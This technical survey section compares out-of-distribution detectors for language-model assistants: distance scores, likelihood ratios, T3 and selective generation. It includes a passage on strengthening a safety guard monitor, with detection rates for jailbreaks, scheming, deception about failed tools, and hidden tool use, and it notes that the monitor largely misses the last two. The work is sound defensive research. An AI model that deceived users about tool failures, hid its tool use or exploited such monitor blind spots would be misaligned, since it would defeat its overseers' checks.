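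Suppose a customer reports a stolen card, and the model is equally likely to begin its reply with "Sorry", "Please", "First" or "To", so the MSP is 0.25. If the model has four equally good options at each of ten positions, the reply has a perplexity of 4, even though every version is correct. Another customer asks for the capital of France, and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99, for a perplexity of about 1.01. A detector based on confidence would flag the fraud report and accept the geography question.

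In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty. Perplexity reflects ambiguity in the data, such as the choice between wordings, while the distance of an embedding from the training data reflects a lack of similar examples. The geography question involves neither kind for a broadly trained assistant, so detecting that it is OOD for the bank requires comparing it with the bank's own messages.

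Energy is also harder to use with open-ended replies. When LLaMA wrote class labels, its sum could be limited to the first tokens of the class names. An open-ended reply has no such list, so the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and mostly reflects how highly the model scores its next few words.

### Distance against perplexity in summarisation and translation

Ren, Luo and colleagues tested both kinds of score on models that generate free text. They used the BBC summarisation and English-to-French translation tasks that Hofmann and colleagues later used to test AP-OOD.

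Their main score adapts relative Mahalanobis distance to a task without classes. For summarisation it works as follows:

1. Average the encoder's final hidden states over the article to get an input embedding, and the decoder's over the summary to get an output embedding.
2. Fit one Gaussian to the input embeddings of 10,000 BBC articles and another to the embeddings of their human-written summaries.
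3. Fit two background Gaussians in the same way to 10,000 general web pages and to the summaries the model writes of them.
4. Score a new article or summary by its distance under the BBC Gaussian minus its distance under the background Gaussian.

Using the model's own summaries in step 3 avoids the need for human-written ones. It also increases the contrast, because the model often writes poor summaries of unfamiliar text. For some CNN articles, its entire summary was "All images are copyrighted".

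The AUROCs for summarisation were:

| Score | CNN and *Daily Mail* | Other news sites | Reddit stories | Forum discussions | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
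| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

Perplexity detects OOD inputs reasonably well on Reddit stories and chat dialogues but does worse than chance on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Subtracting the background distance helps most with input embeddings on news, where the OOD articles share most of their subject matter with the ID ones.

A logistic regression trained to distinguish BBC embeddings from web-page embeddings did even better on CNN and *Daily Mail* (0.997 with input embeddings). However, its scores for other news sites overlapped with its scores for dialogues, while relative distance placed those sites between the BBC and the dialogues. A builder who wants to accept mildly unfamiliar texts needs scores that separate them from very unfamiliar ones.

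In translation, relative distance on input embeddings had AUROCs from 0.943 to 0.969 on passages from the Koran, computing texts, film subtitles and Reddit comments, while perplexity had AUROCs from 0.343 to 0.657. No method worked well on legal texts. Relative distance scored 0.389, perplexity scored 0.392, and the best method in the comparison scored only 0.511. Ren, Luo and colleagues suggest that surface similarity may be the cause, since 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal test set also occurred in the training data, the highest share of any test set.

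Accepting the legal texts did little harm, since their translations were among the best the model produced. A detector that accepts them is therefore useful for predicting translation quality, even though it fails to identify them as coming from outside the training source. The bank, by contrast, wants to decline recipe requests however good the answers would be.

### Selective generation

Selective generation means showing a model's output only when it is likely to be good. Ren, Luo and colleagues tested whether perplexity and distance could predict output quality. Three crowd workers rated each of 400 summaries from 1 to 5. Of these, 100 were of BBC articles, 100 of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, 100 of Reddit posts and 100 of chat dialogues.

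They measured agreement between a score and the ratings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. Scores that rise as quality falls have their signs flipped in this table.

| Predictor | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all sources | Translations, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.286 |
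| Relative distance, input | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.195 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.170 |
| Perplexity and output distance combined | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.356 |

The translation figures compare each score with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, instead of human ratings.

Within the BBC articles, distance barely predicts which summaries are good, while perplexity is moderately informative. On chat dialogues, the τ for perplexity falls to 0.068. Combining the two scores helps because they fail on different data.

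The combination in the last row adds percentile ranks. A summary at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance gets 125, and one at the 90th and 20th gets 110, so the system would withhold the first one sooner. Adding raw values would not work, because distances are much larger than perplexities and would dominate the sum. A linear regression did slightly better on summaries (0.422), but it needed training outputs of known quality, including OOD ones.

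As the system withheld more summaries, it dropped those of Reddit stories and chat dialogues first. It kept nearly all BBC, CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries until it was withholding 30% of the total. For the bank's assistant, a combined score like this could identify supported questions with doubtful answers, which a scope detector alone doesn't do.

These models are encoder-decoders fine-tuned for a single task. Ren, Luo and colleagues expected the method to work on decoder-only models too but did not test any.

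### Likelihood ratios for questions and answers

To use a likelihood ratio with an assistant, the builder has to choose which text to score. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* compares four options for a question q and the answer a that the fine-tuned model generates:

- the question: log p_base(q) − log p_fine-tuned(q)
- the answer by itself, without the question in the prompt: log p_base(a) − log p_fine-tuned(a)
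- the answer given the question: log p_base(a | q) − log p_fine-tuned(a | q)
- the question and answer together, which is the sum of the first and third scores

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested these on specialised versions of Llama 2. MetaMath solves mathematical problems, and law-chat answers legal questions. The ID questions came from MATH, a set of competition problems, and from CaseHOLD, a set of questions about court rulings. The OOD questions came from SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks). The AUROCs were:

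| Model and OOD questions | Question | Answer alone | Answer given question | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath, SQuAD | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.739 | 0.653 |
| MetaMath, BoolQ | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.751 | 0.636 |
| MetaMath, PIQA | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.988 | 0.987 |
| Law-chat, SQuAD | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.392 | 0.205 |
| Law-chat, BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.131 | 0.269 |
| Law-chat, PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.005 | 0.854 |

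Scoring the answer alone is the only option with an AUROC above 0.5 in every row. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms the other options, but their results don't support this. For MetaMath, scoring the answer given the question does better on all three sets, and on PIQA the answer alone has the lowest AUROC of the four.

Besides the shortness of the questions, the training loss may help explain why the question score fails. Developers often fine-tune assistants with a loss that covers only the answers, so training does not directly make ID questions more probable.

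Scoring the answer makes sense because specialised models can respond strangely to questions outside their domain. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath, a mathematics model, started from 30 of the 50 states having them, calculated that this was 60%, multiplied back to 30 and gave 30 as its answer.

The near-total reversal for law-chat is harder to understand, but a short derivation suggests a cause. The fine-tuned model generates the answer itself. Averaged over the answers it might give to q, the third score is therefore

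−KL(p_fine-tuned(· | q) ‖ p_base(· | q))

This is never positive, and it falls as the two models' answers diverge. The score measures how much fine-tuning changed the answers to a question, so it ranks ID questions correctly only if fine-tuning changed their answers the most. That is plausible for MetaMath, which learned to write out calculations. If law-chat's training changed its general conversational style more than its answers about court rulings, general questions would get the lower scores and look familiar. Length could have the same effect, because longer answers have more tokens over which divergence can add up.

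A builder needs some labelled OOD questions to find out which version of these ratios works and whether high or low values indicate OOD inputs. Comparing a public base model with its general-purpose assistant would measure the effect of general post-training, which has nothing to do with banking. The bank would have to fine-tune a model on its own messages to use them as the reference.

### Harmless prompts as the reference set

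T3, the detector that Ganguly and colleagues fit on harmless prompts, embeds each prompt with three sentence encoders and computes four features in each embedding space. Two of them use a ball around each reference prompt that reaches to its k-th nearest reference neighbour:

- Precision records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls.
- Density counts how many of them contain it.

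The other two use a ball around the new prompt that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the test batch:

- Recall is the share of reference prompts inside that ball.
- Coverage records whether it contains any reference prompt at all.

T3 then fits the resulting twelve numbers with either a simple density model or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the reference data. The table lists AUROCs for the support vector machine version and for two plain distances in a single embedding space.

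| OOD texts | T3 | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social media posts) | 0.994 | 0.803 | 0.726 |
| Civil Comments (toxic news-site comments) | 0.968 | 0.800 | 0.623 |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958 | 0.425 | 0.272 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.536 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 0.379 | 0.224 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.221 | 0.252 |
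| XSTest | 0.580 | 0.450 | 0.229 |

T3 performs best in every row, but the comparison does not control for the source of the texts. The harmless prompts come from collections of instructions for assistants, such as Alpaca and Dolly, while the toxic texts in the first two rows come from social media and news sites. A detector that only distinguished instructions from social media posts would also do well on OffensEval. Scoring the inoffensive posts in that dataset would have been a natural check. Ganguly and colleagues also do not report matching the texts by length.

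Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC below 0.3 on four of the sets, so it usually ranks harmful requests there as more typical than harmless ones. The harmful requests may form a tight group near the middle of the more varied harmless ones, which would explain the reversal, as it did in Saghir's tests.

The best evidence that T3 detects more than a text's source comes from OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous and prompts that are actually harmful. Both classes and the reference set came from this benchmark. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.790 for CIDER, a nearest-neighbour method, and 0.931 for DuoGuard, a specialised safety classifier. But on pairs of preferred and rejected answers from the dialogue dataset hh-rlhf, T3 and every other method scored about 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the reference texts, because many of the preferred answers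 contain profanity and closely resemble the rejected ones. However, they list hh-rlhf in their appendix as a source of T3's main reference set, which they describe in the main text as free of toxic examples.

T3's scores depend on the other prompts in the test batch, which is a practical concern. If a hateful tweet is scored with thousands of similar ones, its nearest neighbours in the batch are close, so its ball is small and contains no harmless reference prompts. In ordinary traffic, where such tweets are rare, its neighbours would be further away, and the larger ball might include some harmless prompts and make the tweet look normal. Batch size also matters, because the expected recall of an ID prompt is k/n for a batch of n prompts. With only precision and density, which do not depend on the batch, T3's FPR95 on four test sets was 21% to 35%, compared with 0.1% to 1.6% with all four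 features.

Some of those FPR95 figures don't fit the definition that Ganguly and colleagues give, which is the share of safe prompts flagged. In a test with 46 jailbreak prompts disguised as study questions and 250 safe prompts, they report 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. The OR-Bench figures likewise correspond to whole numbers of its 600 harmful prompts but not of its 1,500 safe ones. The published rates are therefore probably the share of harmful prompts that get through when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones.

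### Adding a detector to a safety monitor

Feng and colleagues tested whether OOD scores can support a safety classifier instead of replacing it. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a restricted training set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They trained a guard model, a language model with a classification head, on these conversations and tested it on seven kinds of misbehaviour that the training set leaves out.

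The Mahalanobis detector fits a single Gaussian to the guard model's final hidden states on safe training conversations. The perplexity detector is a separate language model fine-tuned on the same conversations. A weighted sum combines them with the guard model:

s(x) = s_guard(x) + λ · s_OOD(x)

Feng and colleagues use the largest λ that doesn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so tuning requires no OOD examples. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. With Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, the shares of unsafe conversations caught were:

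| Unsafe conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
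| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues summarise this as an improvement in average recall from 39% to 45%, but their average includes the familiar kinds in the first row. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall is lower but improves slightly more, from 31.3% to 39.2%.

The gains are uneven, and no combination catches even a tenth of the conversations involving tool deception, hidden tool use or insecure code. Perplexity averages over all tokens, and a lie about a failed tool call may contain only a few unusual ones. Sycophantic answers contain flattering language throughout, so averaging weakens the signal less. Feng and colleagues examined Mahalanobis distance by plotting the hidden states of a larger guard model. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe, and the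 detector brought the largest relative improvements on test sets far from that line.

With Qwen2.5 models, the best combination at 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. Length is unlikely to explain the gains, because Feng and colleagues found that simple measures such as length and complexity do not easily separate the test sets from familiar conversations.

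Out-of-distribution scores can also flag harmless conversations that are unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%. This casts doubt on one of T3's strongest results, its stable AUROC across 14 languages. That test compares harmful prompts in each language with safe prompts, and a detector that flagged anything outside its usual language would look equally stable. Ruling this out would require testing T3 on harmless text in the same 14 languages.

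Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference set cut its false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%. So few examples can have this effect because distant points greatly increase the variance of a fitted Gaussian. Suppose the reference set has 40,000 conversations, with a variance of 0.01 in some direction, and Swahili texts lie 10 units away in that direction. Their squared Mahalanobis distance is 10² / 0.01 = 10,000. Adding 20 of them raises the variance by about 20 × 10² / 40,000 = 0.05, to 0.06, which reduces the squared distance to about 1,700.

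The same sensitivity could make the detector miss harmful conversations in Swahili. Recall on the misbehaviour sets stayed the same after the change, but none of those sets tests for this. A bank that adds a few harmless messages in a new style should also test the detector on unsupported requests in that style.

### Detecting wrong answers instead of unfamiliar requests

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats the prediction of each token as a classification over the vocabulary and uses OOD scores to predict whether an answer is wrong.

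One score, fDBD, measures how far the last hidden state h is from the point where the model would prefer another token. For a token c it is

distance to c = (top logit − logit of c) / ‖w_top − w_c‖

where the w are the tokens' weight vectors in the output layer. The method averages this over the k most likely alternatives, divides by the distance of h from the mean hidden state in training, and averages over all tokens in the answer. For example, a top logit of 12, an alternative with 9 and weight vectors 1.5 apart give a distance of 2. If h lies 40 from the mean, that alternative contributes 0.05. Small values signal uncertainty, so the anomaly score is the negative.

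The mean of h over the training data is unknown for most language models. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replace it with the point at which the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible, which they can compute from the output layer's weights alone. In Llama 3.2 3B that point is the origin, so a second score, NCI, reduces to the top logit divided by the length of h. This version gave an AUROC of 0.661 on CSQA, a set of common-sense questions, compared with 0.628 when they estimated the mean from the dataset's training questions.

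The table gives AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones. AQuA, like GSM8K, is a set of mathematical problems.

| Assistant | Score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| | NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| | fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Perplexity | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| | NCI | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
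| | fDBD | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

The scores add less than a millisecond per token and need only one answer per question. On Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, fDBD still beat perplexity on all three datasets, while NCI was slightly worse than perplexity on GSM8K (0.758 against 0.769). Liu, Pourreza and colleagues note that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, as in TriviaQA.

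In each test, the right and wrong answers were to questions from the same dataset. The study therefore tested misclassification detection in free text, and did not test whether the scores can detect an unsupported request. If an assistant answers the lasagne question correctly, both methods should rate the answer as likely to be correct.

### Asking the assistant

A builder can also describe the assistant's scope in a prompt and ask a language model whether a request falls within it. The description can include rules that an embedding distance can't express directly, such as that the assistant may raise a card limit but not lower one.

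Asking the assistant to choose between two answers turns an open-ended task back into binary classification, so MSP becomes meaningful again. The score should come from the probabilities of the two answers, because a written verdict alone leaves no threshold to adjust. Llama Guard, for example, is a safety classifier that writes "safe" or "unsafe". In Ganguly's tests of the 1-billion-parameter version, replacing the written verdict with a softmax over the logits of those two words raised AUROC from 0.571 to 0.739 on Civil Comments and from 0.603 to 0.822 on OffensEval.

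Written judgements have produced modest results so far. Feng and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned model to rate conversations from 0 to 100 for compliance with a set of principles. Across seven unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, it caught an average of only 13.6% of cases, compared with 31.3% for the trained guard model. It sometimes gave safe conversations very low ratings, so keeping false alarms at 1% required an extreme threshold. Asking the model how certain it was proved more useful as a supplement to the guard model, raising recall to 34.0% while flagging only 1.1% of the harmless Swahili conversations.

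Those prompts asked about safety, but the Llama 3 8B model that Zou and colleagues tested also did poorly at labelling banking requests "unknown". Both models are much weaker than current assistants, which may well follow a written scope better.

Prepending a language model's safety analysis to each prompt before embedding it is less promising. When Ganguly and colleagues tried this on OR-Bench, T3's AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.858. They suspect that the added labels moved the embeddings of borderline safe prompts closer to those of harmful ones.

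Calling a large model for every message is slow and expensive. In Ganguly's timing tests, T3 took 60 to 156 milliseconds for a batch of 8 to 64 texts, while MD-Judge, a safety judge with 7 billion parameters, took 1.1 to 1.5 seconds. A bank can reduce the cost by scoring every message with a cheap detector and sending a message to the large model only when the detector's score is uncertain.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are unsupported. The lightweight first-stage detector accepts the 8,500 with the lowest scores and passes the other 1,500, of which 80 are unsupported, to the large language model. If that model correctly rejects 90% of those 80 and wrongly rejects 2% of the 1,420 supported requests, the system makes 72 correct rejections and about 28 false ones, with 85% fewer calls to the large model. The first stage wrongly accepts the other 20 unsupported requests. It is most likely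 to make this mistake with near-OOD requests, such as those about share trading, so the bank should choose the first threshold by checking how many of them it lets through.

### What carries over, score by score

| Score | What carries over | What needs changing | Untested on current assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Works as a score when the model answers a closed question | Ask whether the request is in scope and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" | Accuracy on near-OOD requests with a detailed written scope |
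| Energy | Little, without a fixed set of labels | Restrict it to the answers to a closed question | Energy over the whole vocabulary as a test of scope |
| Perplexity | Some information about answer quality on familiar tasks | Combine it with a distance | Whether it still predicts quality when answers vary widely in style |
| Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance | The whole method, including with a separate encoder | Use the deployment's own messages, covering all supported languages and styles | Near-OOD requests within long conversations |
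| Relative Mahalanobis distance | The subtraction of a background distance | Fit the background to general requests for assistants | Decoders that write open-ended replies |
| Likelihood ratio | The comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned one | Fine-tune on the deployment's messages, and use labelled examples to choose what to score | Which version works for a general assistant |
| Detector trained on outliers | Training on known failures or unsupported requests | Keep a distance score for unfamiliar kinds | Whether more varied outliers generalise reliably |
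| Conformal p-value | The limit on false alarms | Calibrate on independent conversations, since turns in one conversation are related | How quickly changes in customers' use of the assistant break the calibration |

The row on outliers draws on another test by Feng and colleagues, who trained guard models on six of the seven kinds of misbehaviour and tested them on the seventh. To separate the effect of variety from that of similarity between test sets, they compared each model's detections with the combined detections of guard models trained on one extra kind each. Variety clearly helped the models detect hidden tool use and scheming but made little difference for most of the other kinds.

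Distances from a separate encoder are the easiest scores to transfer, because they do not depend on how the assistant works. The bank can switch to a newer assistant and keep the detector, as long as customers keep sending the same kinds of message. Scores computed from the assistant's own probabilities or hidden states need refitting and recalibration whenever the model changes.
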